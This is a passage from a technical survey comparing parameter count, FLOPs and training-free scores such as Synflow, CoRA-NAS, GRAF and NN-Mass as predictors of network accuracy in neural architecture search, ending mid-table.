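A high correlation in such a comparison can also come from a reversed ranking. Yang and colleagues list 0.891 for the score MeCo on the size space, as high as Synflow's, but this is the absolute value of a negative correlation. A researcher who chose the networks with the highest MeCo scores there would get some of the worst ones.

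### Why parameter count and FLOPs disagree

Parameter count and FLOPs correlate equally with accuracy on NAS-Bench-201 because they rank its networks in the same order. Each cell design repeats at every stage, and the widths and feature map sizes are fixed, so adding a convolution raises both counts in fixed proportion.

On the size space, each layer's width can vary separately. Layers near the input work on 32×32 maps and layers near the output on 8×8 maps, so a weight near the input takes 16 times as many FLOPs as one near the output. FLOPs therefore depend mainly on the widths of the early layers. FLOPs have a correlation of 0.512 with accuracy, against 0.824 for parameter count, which suggests that the widths of the later layers matter more for accuracy. NASWOT's correlation is close to that of FLOPs on each of the three datasets, probably because most ReLU units are also in the early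 layers, where the maps are large.

By contrast, *Prioritized Architecture Sampling with Monto-Carlo Tree Search* reports that accuracy correlates more strongly with FLOPs (0.66) than with parameter count (0.32) on NAS-Bench-Macro, a set of small image networks. Each network has eight positions, and each position holds a small block, a large block or an identity block that passes its input on unchanged, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 networks. Each network's accuracy is the average of three training runs on CIFAR-10.

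In these networks, width doubles whenever the side length of the feature maps halves. A large block with 256 channels on a 4×4 map has about 825,000 weights, while one with 128 channels on an 8×8 map has about 216,000. Both need 13 to 14 million multiply-adds. Parameter count therefore depends mostly on the last few blocks, while FLOPs depend about equally on blocks at both stages. The most accurate network, with 93.13% accuracy, 2.0 million weights and 85.2 million FLOPs, has an identity block in its last position. Using an identity block there instead of a large one saves many weights and evidently lowers accuracy only slightly.

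Which measure predicts accuracy better therefore depends on whether the networks differ mainly in their early or late layers, and on which layers limit accuracy.

### CoRA-NAS as a rival method

Yang and colleagues propose CoRA-NAS, so they have an interest in how it compares. Its training-free ranking combines parameter count, Synflow, two parts of AZ-NAS, and jacov, a score based on how a network's output responds to small changes in different images. Each network gets a percentile rank on all five, and the method adds the logarithms of those ranks. If one score's ranking clearly runs opposite to the rest, the method drops that score without using any accuracies. This happened only once, on NAS-Bench-101, where dropping jacov raised the correlation from 0.628 to 0.664.

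On the size space, the combined ranking correlates less well with accuracy than parameter count alone does (0.747 against 0.824). Equal weights are part of the problem, because a structural measure that works on other spaces only adds noise here but still counts as much as parameter count. Leaving out the trainability part of AZ-NAS raises the correlation to 0.807, and leaving out jacov raises it to 0.792. Leaving out parameter count lowers it to 0.690.

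The version of CoRA-NAS with brief training recovers the lost correlation on the size space, reaching 0.894, a statistical tie with Synflow's 0.891. It trains about 6.4% of the networks for about 15% of the usual epochs, which takes roughly 1% of the compute needed to train them all. It extends their accuracy curves to estimate final accuracy, then fits a model that corrects the ranking of the remaining networks. Its results aren't directly comparable with those of parameter count, which requires no training.

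Combining scores can help more when some trained networks are available. On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-100, Krishnakumar and colleagues fitted a model to the accuracies of 100 networks and tested it on 1,000 others. The model reached a Spearman correlation of 0.640 when given a description of each network's cell, and 0.907 when given only the 13 predictors. Adding the cell description to the predictors made almost no difference.

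Krishnakumar and colleagues also tested how much of Synflow's success comes from giving large cells higher scores, measuring size as the number of connections that do something. On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-100, cell size has a Pearson correlation of 0.57 with Synflow and 0.35 with accuracy. They divided Synflow by the cell size plus a constant and adjusted the constant. When this lowered Synflow's correlation with size to 0.35, its correlation with accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.71. When it removed the correlation with size almost completely, the correlation with accuracy fell to 0.64. Synflow therefore scores large cells too highly, but most of its predictive power on this benchmark doesn't depend on cell size. On the DARTS space, however, NASWOT's correlation with accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.03 when they removed its correlation with the number of convolutions.

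### Ranking networks and choosing one

In architecture search, finding a good network matters more than ranking networks well. Yang and colleagues drew 3,000 networks from NAS-Bench-201, recorded the test accuracy of the network each predictor selected, and repeated this five times. The table gives the results on CIFAR-100.

| Predictor | Spearman correlation | Accuracy of the chosen network (%) |
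|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.728 | 70.73 |
| Synflow | 0.761 | 71.47 |
| NASWOT | 0.767 | 68.74 |
| ZiCo | 0.797 | 70.73 |
| AZ-NAS | 0.900 | 69.99 |
| CoRA-NAS, training-free ranking | 0.932 | 71.09 |
| CoRA-NAS, with brief training | 0.951 | 73.32 |
| Best network in the sample | – | 73.37 |

Parameter count misses the best network by 2.6 points. On ImageNet16-120 it misses by 4.5 points, and on CIFAR-10 by 0.6.

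A score that ranks networks better often doesn't pick a better one. AZ-NAS ranks networks far more accurately than parameter count does, but picks slightly worse ones on CIFAR-100. The networks ZiCo picks have exactly the same average accuracy and variation between runs as those picked by parameter count on all three datasets, so the two almost certainly chose the same networks, the largest in each sample. ZiCo's higher correlation must come from ranking the other networks better, which doesn't help find the best one.

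Synflow's average is 0.7 points higher than parameter count's, but the difference could easily be chance. Synflow's results have a standard deviation of 2.5 points across the five runs, compared with 0.4 for parameter count.

In a similar test, Li and colleagues got different results for some scores. On the same benchmark and dataset, the network selected using Synflow reached only 62.2% accuracy, and the one selected using parameter count reached 71.1%. They also found that parameter count generally had the highest correlation with accuracy on NAS-Bench-201, while Yang and colleagues found ten scores with higher correlations. Differences in implementation and sampling may explain these disagreements and the conflicting SNIP results on language models. Parameter count is simpler to compute, and its results are much more consistent between studies.

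On the size space, the network with the most parameters is nearly as accurate as the best one. In tests by Li and colleagues, choosing networks by parameter count gave 70.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, where the best network reached 70.9%, and 44.7% on ImageNet16-120, where the best reached 46.7%.

Parameter count and FLOPs also correlate less well with accuracy among the most accurate networks, and the correlations kept falling as Li and colleagues narrowed the comparison to smaller shares of top networks. On NAS-Bench-201, only Zen-score, which measures how much an untrained network's output changes when noise is added to its input, avoided a large fall. Among the top 5% of networks, several scores beat parameter count on some benchmarks.

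### Choosing networks under a cost limit

Li and colleagues also compared predictors under limits on computation, which is closer to asking which networks do best with similar amounts of it. They searched a space of networks modelled on MobileNetV2, each using at most 600 million FLOPs, and trained each chosen network on ImageNet for 150 epochs. They compared the results with one-shot search, which trains a single large network containing all the candidates.

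| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Search cost (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot search | 74.39 | 200 |
| NTK condition number | 73.63 | 37 |
| GradSign | 73.17 | 9.7 |
| FLOPs | 73.08 | 1.5 |
| Parameter count | 72.87 | 0.03 |
| Zen-score | 71.78 | 1.6 |
| Synflow | 70.02 | 8.8 |

The NTK condition number estimates how evenly training will reduce different kinds of error. It is the only training-free score in the test that beats parameter count by more than 0.5 points, and it takes over 1,000 times as much computation. The FLOPs limit is a maximum, so the chosen networks may differ in FLOPs. The results still show that parameter count is useful under such a limit, and that some scores that correlate well on benchmarks do worse.

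Energy and speed limits gave similar results. On NAS-Bench-201, most scores found networks close to the best when energy use, measured on a small GPU for portable devices, was limited to less than 10 millijoules per image. With limits above 20 millijoules, only parameter count, FLOPs and jacov found several networks close to the best. On the size space, with a limit of about 50 milliseconds, only parameter count, SNIP and Zen-score came close to the best.

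### The DARTS space

Yang and colleagues scored 3,000 networks from the DARTS space and compared the rankings with the accuracies predicted by NAS-Bench-301. They also recorded the best predicted accuracy among the ten networks that each method ranked highest.

| Predictor | Spearman correlation | Best of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CoRA-NAS, with brief training | 0.516 | 94.28 |
| Parameter count | 0.508 | 94.30 |
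| AZ-NAS | 0.477 | 94.26 |
| CoRA-NAS, training-free ranking | 0.470 | 94.22 |
| Synflow | 0.193 | 94.08 |
| Random choice | – | 93.82 |

Parameter count does as well as any method here, but it beats random choice by only half a point. Synflow's correlation is much lower than parameter count's, which shows that the two measures can differ a lot on some spaces.

In a second test, Yang and colleagues chose networks from a pool of 100,000 and trained each from scratch five times on CIFAR-10. The network CoRA-NAS chose using brief training had an error of 2.81% and 4.56 million weights. A randomly chosen network had an error of 3.09% and 3.23 million weights, and the AZ-NAS choice had an error of 3.11% and 4.26 million weights. The AZ-NAS network had about a million more weights than the random one but was no more accurate. Yang and colleagues didn't train a network chosen by parameter count,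 so the test can't show whether the brief training was worth the extra computation.

Published correlations for a single score also need checking, because they can depend on settings such as batch size. Peng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Neural Network Evaluation with Sample-Wise Activation Patterns*, propose SWAP, which records each unit's on-or-off pattern over a batch of images and counts the different patterns. On 1,000 trained networks from the DARTS space, its correlation with accuracy was 0.93 for a batch of 8 images but 0.65 for a batch of 128.

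Peng and colleagues also multiply the score by a bell-shaped function of the parameter count to favour networks of a chosen size. Earlier work on SWAP gave a correlation of 0.77 for this version on NAS-Bench-101, but Yang and colleagues got only 0.40.

### Transformers and recurrent networks

Li and colleagues extended the comparison to 200 convolutional networks and 100 Vision Transformers, all published networks trained on ImageNet without extra data. In both groups, parameter count and FLOPs correlated more strongly with accuracy than the training-free scores did. The networks differ widely in size and in training recipe, so the test favours measures of size and doesn't isolate the effect of design.

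ViT-Bench-101 is a collection of smaller Vision Transformers. Yang and colleagues tested 200 of them against accuracies on ImageNet and three smaller image sets. Each smaller set had two versions of training, with and without distillation, in which a network learns to copy a stronger one.

| Predictor | Mean Spearman correlation, seven tests | ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.445 | 0.225 |
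| jacov | 0.417 | 0.217 |
| L-SWAG | 0.395 | 0.219 |
| CoRA-NAS, training-free ranking | 0.365 | 0.002 |
| AZ-NAS | 0.222 | 0.003 |

Parameter count has the highest mean correlation with accuracy, even though L-SWAG was designed for Vision Transformers and uses image labels. But the correlations for parameter count range from 0.06 on a set of medical images to 0.86 on flower images with distillation. The accuracies of these networks span only about 2 points, so small differences between training runs can change the ranking. In one test, on CIFAR-100 with distillation, the CoRA-NAS ranking had a correlation of 0.889, against 0.619 for parameter count.

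Peng and colleagues tested how well different measures predict the performance of 500 BERT-style language models, trained by Serianni and Kalita, on language-understanding tasks. The Spearman correlation with performance was 0.653 for parameter count, 0.652 for FLOPs and 0.711 for SWAP. A score based on how strongly each attention head favours particular tokens reached 0.666, and the other seven scores were all below 0.18. SWAP's lead is modest, and its developers ran the test.

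All these scores do poorly on NAS-Bench-NLP, a set of recurrent language models, which read text one token at a time and carry information forward in an internal state. Yang and colleagues ranked the networks by perplexity. The two parts of AZ-NAS that they use don't apply to recurrent cells, so they compared only parameter count, Synflow and jacov. Jacov did best, at 0.31, so parameter count scored at most 0.31. Earlier work had reported 0.56 for jacov, but Yang and colleagues couldn't reproduce this with any of five implementations.

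Brief training worked much better on these recurrent models: the loss on held-out text after eight epochs had a correlation of about 0.92 with final performance. The correction step in CoRA-NAS didn't benefit from this, because it relies on a description of the networks' cells to extend results from a few trained networks to the rest. For these networks, that description predicts performance poorly, with a correlation of 0.25.

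## Counting operations, paths and connections in the network graph

Several training-free scores predict accuracy on NAS-Bench-201 mainly because they reflect how many convolutions a cell contains. Kadlecová, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Surprisingly Strong Performance Prediction with Neural Graph Features*, then tested whether simple counts from a network's graph predict accuracy better.

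### Scores that follow the number of convolutions

Kadlecová and colleagues plotted NASWOT, a score based on the on-or-off patterns of ReLU units, against accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks fell into clusters, one for each number of convolutions in the cell, and the score rose with the number of convolutions. This is probably because each convolution in these cells adds its own ReLU units, and NASWOT grows with the number of units. Another score, l2_norm, adds up the sizes of the untrained weights and is the same for every cell with the same number of convolutions.

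Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rises with the number of convolutions, so such scores correlate well with accuracy across the whole benchmark. The correlation is often much weaker among cells with the same number of convolutions. For example, jacov's correlation with accuracy is 0.8 among cells with one convolution and 0 among cells with five. Most other scores also ranked cells with many convolutions poorly. This probably contributes to the weak correlations that Li and colleagues found among the most accurate networks, which tend to have many convolutions.

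The comparison fixes the training recipe and the number of convolutions, but networks in the same cluster don't all have the same parameter count or FLOPs. Each cluster groups networks by their total number of 3×3 and 1×1 convolutions, and a 3×3 convolution has nine times as many weights as a 1×1 convolution of the same width.

The dependence on convolutions is less direct in other search spaces. In the DARTS space, the number of convolutions predicted accuracy better than every training-free score except NASWOT, which was only slightly better. Kadlecová and colleagues include parameter count and FLOPs among these scores, so the number of convolutions was also a better predictor than the number of weights. On TransNAS-Bench-101, performance on some tasks doesn't rise with the number of convolutions, which helps explain why the scores do poorly there.

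### Neural graph features

Kadlecová and colleagues call their measures neural graph features, or GRAF. They treat a cell as a graph in which data flows from an input node to an output node. In NAS-Bench-201 the operations sit on the edges between nodes, while in NAS-Bench-101 they sit on the nodes. The features are:

- the number of times the cell uses each operation
- the length of the shortest path from input to output
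- the length of the longest such path
- the out-degree of the input node, which is the number of edges leaving it
- the in-degree of the output node, which is the number of edges entering it
- the average in-degree and out-degree of the nodes in between

Every feature except the operation counts has a separate version for each subset of the operations. For example, the shortest path over skip connections alone shows whether data can reach the output unchanged. The longest path over skips and 3×3 convolutions excludes any route that uses pooling. If no path exists, the feature is set to one more than the maximum number of nodes in a cell.

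The table lists some features of two NAS-Bench-201 cells, whose nodes are numbered 0 (input) to 3 (output). Cell A has 3×3 convolutions on edges 0→1 and 2→3 and skip connections on 1→2 and 0→3. Cell B has 3×3 convolutions on 0→1 and 0→2 and skip connections on 1→3 and 2→3. The remaining edges are empty.

| Feature | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of 3×3 convolutions | 2 | 2 |
| Number of skips | 2 | 2 |
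| Shortest path over skips only | 1 | No path (recorded as 5) |
| Longest path over skips and 3×3 convolutions | 3 | 2 |
| Out-degree of the input, counting skips and 3×3 convolutions | 2 | 2 |
| Out-degree of the input, counting 3×3 convolutions only | 1 | 2 |

The two cells give networks with the same number of weights, the same FLOPs and the same operation counts, but different path lengths and degrees. Cell A applies two convolutions in sequence and adds the unchanged input to the result, while cell B applies two convolutions side by side and adds their outputs.

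The number of features grows quickly with the number of operations. NAS-Bench-101 has 47 features and the DARTS space has 1,540. Computing them takes well under a second per network and requires no images, weights or graphics processor.

Kadlecová and colleagues also found that some parameter counts in NAS-Bench-201 include weights that can't affect the network's output. In 6,180 of the benchmark's 15,625 cells, at least one operation receives only zeros or has no route to the output, but its weights are still counted. The researchers removed these cells and tested on the remaining 9,445.

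Using one graph measure at a time works less well. *Graph-based Neural Architecture Search with Operation Embeddings* (2021) computed various graph measures for 19,020 networks and singled out two related to accuracy. Average path length had a Pearson correlation of 0.32 with accuracy. The clustering coefficient, which measures how often a node's neighbours are also connected to each other, had a correlation of −0.39. Based on the squared correlations, each measure alone accounts for only 10 to 15% of the variation in accuracy.

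### Predicting accuracy with a random forest

GRAF gives a list of numbers for each network but no rule for turning them into a ranking. Kadlecová and colleagues therefore trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on networks whose accuracy was known, then used it to rank the other networks in the benchmark. They trained on 32, 128 or 1,024 networks and repeated each test with 50 random seeds.

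GRAF was compared with a one-hot encoding and with a set of 13 training-free scores, including parameter count and FLOPs. The one-hot encoding is a string of zeros and ones that records which operation sits where and how the nodes connect. The table gives the average Kendall's τ on CIFAR-10 for 32, 128 and 1,024 training networks, in that order.

| Input to the random forest | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | DARTS space |
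|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot encoding | 0.39 / 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.24 / 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.19 / 0.32 / 0.48 |
| One-hot, parameter count and FLOPs | 0.56 / 0.65 / 0.74 | 0.32 / 0.45 / 0.60 | 0.27 / 0.38 / 0.48 |
| 13 training-free scores | 0.69 / 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.48 / 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.34 / 0.38 |
| GRAF | 0.63 / 0.74 / 0.83 | 0.54 / 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.38 / 0.52 / 0.61 |
| GRAF, parameter count and FLOPs | 0.64 / 0.74 / 0.83 | 0.53 / 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.39 / 0.53 / 0.63 |
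| GRAF and 13 training-free scores | 0.70 / 0.78 / 0.84 | 0.56 / 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.40 / 0.53 / 0.64 |

GRAF beats the one-hot encoding everywhere, although both describe the same graph. With the one-hot encoding, the forest has to learn from examples which combinations of zeros and ones mean a long path, whereas GRAF gives it the path length directly. GRAF also beats the training-free scores in the DARTS space and on NAS-Bench-101. On NAS-Bench-201, the scores do better until the forest has 1,024 training networks.

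Adding parameter count and FLOPs to GRAF barely changes the results. On NAS-Bench-201, GRAF's operation counts already determine the parameter count, so the gain from GRAF comes from adding structural information to a measure of size. Because the tests rank networks of all sizes together, they don't show how well the features would rank networks with equal FLOPs.

### The cost of the training examples

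Predicting accuracy from parameter count requires no trained networks. The table has no row for parameter count and FLOPs on their own, but the Spearman correlations that Yang and colleagues reported for parameter count allow a rough comparison. If parameter count and accuracy followed a joint normal distribution, these would correspond to Kendall correlations of about 0.53 on NAS-Bench-201, 0.27 on NAS-Bench-101 and 0.35 in the DARTS space.

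By this estimate, GRAF with 32 trained networks is clearly better than parameter count on NAS-Bench-101 and moderately better on NAS-Bench-201. In the DARTS space, GRAF scores 0.38 and parameter count about 0.35, a gap smaller than the variation between seeds (0.05). With 1,024 trained networks, GRAF is well ahead in all three spaces. The estimate is approximate, partly because the two teams tested different samples of networks.

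The estimate also shows how little a model can learn from a few examples. In the DARTS space, the forest given the one-hot encoding, parameter count and FLOPs scored only 0.27 when trained on 32 networks. Sorting the networks by parameter count would probably have done better.

Training 1,024 networks also takes a lot of compute for someone who wants only one good network. On NAS-Bench-201, it means training 11% of the cells that Kadlecová and colleagues kept. Even if the 1,024 are chosen at random, the best of them will on average rank in the top 0.1% of the search space. The best of 32 will on average rank in the top 3%, so a predictor can help more when few networks have been trained.

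Kadlecová and colleagues also tested a search that used GRAF and the training-free scores to choose which network to train next. On ImageNet16-120, it needed fewer trained networks on average than searches guided by other predictors. On CIFAR-10, a competing method called SemiNAS caught up in the later stages.

GRAF can also help more complex predictors, such as BRP-NAS, a graph neural network, which reads a network's graph directly. With 1,024 training networks from the DARTS space, adding GRAF raised its τ from 0.58 to 0.67, above the 0.64 of the best random forest in the table. Path lengths and degrees evidently helped BRP-NAS even though it could in principle compute them from the graph.

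### Which features matter

To see which features contribute most, Kadlecová and colleagues combined the training-free scores with one group of features at a time, then with all groups but one. On NAS-Bench-201 with 1,024 training networks, adding node degrees alone helped prediction most, while removing the shortest path lengths from the full set hurt it most. Removing operation counts made little difference, probably because the forest can infer them from the remaining features or from the parameter count and FLOPs.

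Many of the features are exact linear combinations of others, and removing them leaves 72 features on NAS-Bench-201 and 546 in the DARTS space. In the DARTS space, the removal lowered τ from 0.52 to 0.44 with 128 training networks. A decision tree splits on one feature at a time, so it can't easily reconstruct a removed feature that was the sum of several others.

The most useful inputs depend on the task. The table lists the top three for forests that received GRAF and all the training-free scores, ranked by how much each input shifted the predictions on average.

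| Benchmark and task | Three most important inputs |
|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-10 | jacov, NASWOT, FLOPs |
| NAS-Bench-101, CIFAR-10 | Shortest path over convolutions, l2_norm, Zen-score |
| DARTS space, CIFAR-10 | NASWOT, parameter count, longest path over pooling from the cell's second input |
| TransNAS-Bench-101, scene recognition | Parameter count, FLOPs, average out-degree over 3×3 convolutions |
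| TransNAS-Bench-101, jigsaw | Input out-degree over empty edges and 1×1 convolutions, FLOPs, parameter count |
| TransNAS-Bench-101, autoencoding | Shortest path over skips, jacov, Fisher (a gradient score) |

In the autoencoding task, the network must reproduce its input image. The shortest path over skips was the most important feature in all 50 runs, which makes sense because a skip passes detail through unchanged. In scene recognition, parameter count ranked first and FLOPs second. The most important features can also differ between search spaces for the same task, as the three CIFAR-10 rows show.

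These rankings probably understate the importance of parameter count when FLOPs is also a feature. *ZAPS* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.996 between the two on NAS-Bench-201, so the forest can use either one, and the importance is split between them.

Kadlecová and colleagues describe two main limits of GRAF. First, a search space with different operations or a different layout needs new features, and a forest trained on one space doesn't transfer easily to another. Second, the best results still required the training-free scores. The researchers suggest that GRAF may lack some useful graph properties, or that part of a network's accuracy depends on how signals and training behave, which can't be determined from the graph alone.

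### Later uses of graph features

GRAF also predicted running time on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer. With 32 training networks, it had a τ of 0.80 on CIFAR-10, the same as the one-hot encoding with parameter count and FLOPs. GRAF did better than that combination at predicting accuracy on images altered to fool the network. For the strongest alterations in one such test, a forest trained on 1,024 networks had a τ of 0.67 with GRAF and 0.57 with the one-hot encoding, parameter count and FLOPs.

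*AnalogNAS-Bench* (Bessalah, Abdelmoumen and colleagues, 2025) used GRAF to study analog in-memory computing, in which the memory devices that store the weights also do the multiplications. This saves energy but adds noise to the calculations. The paper simulated the noise for the NAS-Bench-201 networks on CIFAR-10. When the networks had not been trained to handle noise, their ranking by accuracy changed a great deal, with a τ of only 0.33 between accuracy on ordinary hardware and accuracy under noise.

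Two cells from that study each have two 3×3 convolutions, one 1×1 convolution, one skip and two pooling operations, so they have the same number of weights and the same FLOPs. They differ only in where the operations are placed, yet under noise one network has 86.02% accuracy and the other 44.27%. Bessalah and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate the effect, so it shows that placement can matter a lot at equal size, but not how often it does.

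Across the benchmark, networks with higher node degrees tended to withstand noise better, while heavy use of 1×1 convolutions was associated with worse results. Parameter count was a poor predictor of accuracy among the networks that the search methods selected. One with 567,000 weights kept 90.04% accuracy after a simulated day of drift in the stored weights, and one with 936,000 weights kept 89.45%. The best network in the benchmark had 802,000 weights and kept 90.53%.

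Two other studies combine structure with training-free scores. In ZAPS, a model uses the scores and a one-hot encoding of the cell to choose which networks to train. After training 200 NAS-Bench-201 networks, it had found 52.3% of the 100 best networks on CIFAR-10 and 65.8% on CIFAR-100, while random choice would find about one of the 100. *Transferrable Surrogates in Expressive Neural Architecture Search Spaces* (Qin, Kadlecová and colleagues, 2025) extended GRAF to much more varied networks, generated with grammar-like rules. It compared predictors built on GRAF and training-free scores with predictors built on language models. A predictor based on the language model BERT gave the best search results, which suggests that hand-made graph features lose some of their advantage when the networks vary more.

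### Measures of architectural complexity

GRAF describes how operations connect but treats each operation as a label. Cooper, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Architectural Complexity of Neural Networks*, instead describe the structure inside the operations. Neural networks store their data and weights in tensors, which are arrays of numbers with one or more indices. Cooper and colleagues define five measures for a block of a network:

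- operation complexity: the number of operations
- tensor complexity: the number of tensors
- arity complexity: the largest number of tensors that any one operation combines
- order complexity: the largest number of different indices in any one operation
- coupling-arity complexity: the largest number of tensors that share one index in any one operation

Matrix multiplication, Y[i,k] = Σⱼ X[i,j]·W[j,k], combines two tensors and has three indices, and no index appears in more than two of the tensors being multiplied. Its arity is 2, its order complexity 3 and its coupling arity 2. A three-way product such as

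Y[p,q,r] = Σᵢ X₁[i,p,q]·X₂[i,p,r]·X₃[i,q,r]

has an arity of 3 and an order complexity of 4. Its coupling arity is 3, because all three tensors share the index i.

| Block | Year | Operations | Tensors | Arity | Order | Coupling arity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layer | 1986 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Convolution | 1998 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Residual block (ResNet) | 2016 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
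| Self-attention (transformer) | 2017 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Vision Mamba | 2024 | 27 | 45 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Deep tree tensor network | 2025 | 5 | 11 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Cooper and colleagues point out that well-known designs were often the first to raise one of these measures. The table gives a history of influential designs but doesn't compare their accuracy. The values also depend on how one writes a block down. For example, self-attention can be written as five operations that each combine two tensors, or as three operations with an arity of 3. Cooper and colleagues chose the version with fewer operations.

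The five measures are nearly independent of parameter count because they ignore the length of each index. A fully connected layer has the same five values whether it has a hundred weights or a hundred million. If the measures predicted accuracy, they would add information that parameter count lacks.

### Do the complexity measures predict accuracy?

Cooper and colleagues trained 3,028 networks, about a third on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Each network begins with the first stage of either ResNet-34 or Swin-T, followed by one randomly generated block of two to five operations. Networks with the same first stage had the same 50-epoch training recipe. Parameter count and FLOPs varied.

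Some of the random blocks lowered accuracy compared with the first stage alone, but many others produced networks more accurate than ResNet or Swin networks with a similar number of weights. Cooper and colleagues made these comparison networks by changing the widths of the original ResNet and Swin models.

The highlighted network has about five layers and 198,342 weights, 8% of MobileNetV2's 2.5 million. It reached 65.52% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 64.29% for MobileNetV2. When both networks were trained for 120 epochs, the lead shrank to 0.63 points.

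Much of this efficiency comes from the ordinary ResNet first stage, which has about 152,000 weights and reaches 62.2% by itself after 120 epochs, only 3.5 points below MobileNetV2. The new block adds 46,342 weights and 4.1 points. It also uses some of its weights in more than one operation, so its parameter count understates its computation, as in the looped language models. Cooper and colleagues compared the two networks by number of weights, not FLOPs, and they trained MobileNetV2 with the recipe for their own networks, which may not suit it. They also singled out their network after seeing the results of about 500 ResNet-based networks on CIFAR-100.

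Cooper and colleagues haven't shown that the complexity measures predict accuracy. They plot accuracy against each measure but report no correlations. They note that many of the best networks use highly complex operations, but 2,330 of the 3,028 networks (77%) have an arity of 4, so most of the best ones would too even if arity were unrelated to accuracy. Only 41 have an arity of 2, too few for a good comparison. Cooper and colleagues write that the framework gives no insight into how networks function or train, and they leave estimating a network's potential from its structure to future work.

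## NN-Mass: the density of skip connections

NN-Mass scores a network directly from the density of its skip connections. Graph features such as path lengths, by contrast, give a ranking only after someone has trained a predictor on networks of known accuracy. Bhardwaj, Li and Marculescu introduced NN-Mass in *How does topology influence gradient propagation and model performance of deep networks* (2019), whose final version appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021. They claim that networks with the same width and the same NN-Mass train similarly and reach similar accuracy, even if one has several times as many weights as the other.

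### Cell density and NN-Mass

Skip connections come in two common kinds. ResNets add an earlier layer's output to a later layer's output. DenseNets, another family of image networks, concatenate outputs, so a later layer receives the earlier outputs as extra inputs and needs extra weights to process them. Bhardwaj, Li and Marculescu built their theory for concatenation.

The networks consist of cells, which are groups of d layers with w neurons each, or w channels in a convolutional network. Each layer receives all w outputs of the previous layer, plus up to t skip inputs, which are outputs picked at random from the layers before that one in the same cell. If t is zero, the network has no skip connections. A large enough t gives an ordinary DenseNet, in which every layer receives all the earlier outputs.

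If the layers are numbered from 0 to d − 1, layer i has w(i − 1) possible skip inputs and uses min{w(i − 1), t} of them. The total for the cell is

S = Σ min{w(i − 1), t}, summed over i from 2 to d − 1.

Cell density ρ is the number of skip inputs used divided by the number possible:

ρ = 2S / (w(d − 1)(d − 2)).

NN-Mass is density multiplied by the number of neurons, much as physical mass is density multiplied by volume. For a network with several cells, it is the sum

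m = Σ w·d·ρ = Σ 2dS / ((d − 1)(d − 2)).

The table works this out for two cells with a width of 8 and at most 10 skip inputs per layer.

| | 16 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Skip inputs used (S) | 138 | 298 |
| Skip inputs possible | 840 | 3,720 |
| Cell density | 0.164 | 0.080 |
| NN-Mass | 21.0 | 20.5 |
| Weights | 2,064 | 4,368 |

In the 16-layer cell, layer 2 can take skip inputs from only 8 earlier neurons, and layers 3 to 15 take 10 skip inputs each, so S is 8 + 13 × 10 = 138. The second cell has half the density and more than twice the weights, but almost the same NN-Mass.

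This holds for deep cells in general. When d is large, S is close to d × t, so NN-Mass is close to 2t, or twice the number of skip inputs per layer. Here that is 20, however many layers the cell has. But if a cell has no effective limit on skip inputs, its density is 1 and its NN-Mass is w × d, which grows with depth.

### How NN-Mass relates to the number of weights

The first result in the paper connects NN-Mass to average degree, the number of links per neuron. For a deep cell it is

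average degree = w + m/2.

The w comes from the ordinary links between neighbouring layers and the m/2 from the skip links. The formula is an approximation that gets closer as cells get deeper. For the two example cells it gives 18.5 and 18.3, while dividing weights by neurons gives 16.1 and 17.1.

Every link has one weight, so multiplying the average degree by the number of neurons gives the parameter count:

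weights ≈ d·w·(w + m/2).

At a fixed width, NN-Mass therefore measures the number of weights per layer, and the parameter count is that number multiplied by the depth. The claim about accuracy is then that extra weights should help networks of the same width if they come from more skip inputs, but make little difference if they come from more layers.

### From NN-Mass to training

The argument for this claim concerns the gradient, which passes back through every layer during training. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks signals in different directions. If they are all close to 1 for every layer before training starts, the network has layerwise dynamical isometry, and no layer amplifies or weakens the signal much.

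The argument has four steps, and the evidence for them differs.

1. Networks with equal width and NN-Mass have equal average degree. Bhardwaj, Li and Marculescu prove this by counting links in deep cells.
2. Their layers then have Jacobians of the same average size, with w + m/2 inputs and w outputs, so the singular values are similar at the start of training. The proof covers deep linear networks, which have no non-linear units such as ReLUs, and random starting weights with the same variance q in every layer.
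3. The same is true of networks with non-linear units. The support for this is an informal argument, which relies on earlier theory about how signals spread through very wide random networks.
4. Networks with similar gradients at the start train similarly and end up with similar accuracy. This is a hypothesis, and the experiments are the evidence for it.

For step 2, the paper proves that the mean singular value E[σ] satisfies

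√(q(w + m/2)) − √(qw) ≤ E[σ] ≤ √(q(w + m/2)) + √(qw).

The formula doesn't include depth, but its bounds are wide. If q is set to 1/(w + m/2), which centres the bounds on 1, they run from 0.34 to 1.66 for both example cells, so two networks could lie at opposite ends. A better reason to expect similar values is that in both cells, every layer after the first two has 18 inputs and 8 outputs, and random matrices of the same size with the same starting distribution have the same singular values on average. Bhardwaj, Li and Marculescu also simulated random matrices for a width of 16, and found that the mean singular value rose with NN-Mass and stayed within the bounds.

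Step 4 is the weakest because the theory covers only one layer at a time. Small effects in each layer build up with depth, which is what differs between the networks. If every layer shrank the signal by 5%, about 46% would remain after the 15 weight layers of the smaller cell and 20% after the 31 of the larger one. Skip connections reduce this problem by giving the gradient shorter routes, but the proof doesn't measure how much.

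### How well NN-Mass fits accuracy

Bhardwaj, Li and Marculescu trained many networks with different depths and skip settings and fitted accuracy to the logarithm of NN-Mass. The table compares the R² of these fits with the R² for parameter count. MNIST is a set of small images of handwritten digits.

| Networks | R², NN-Mass | R², parameter count |
|---|---|---|
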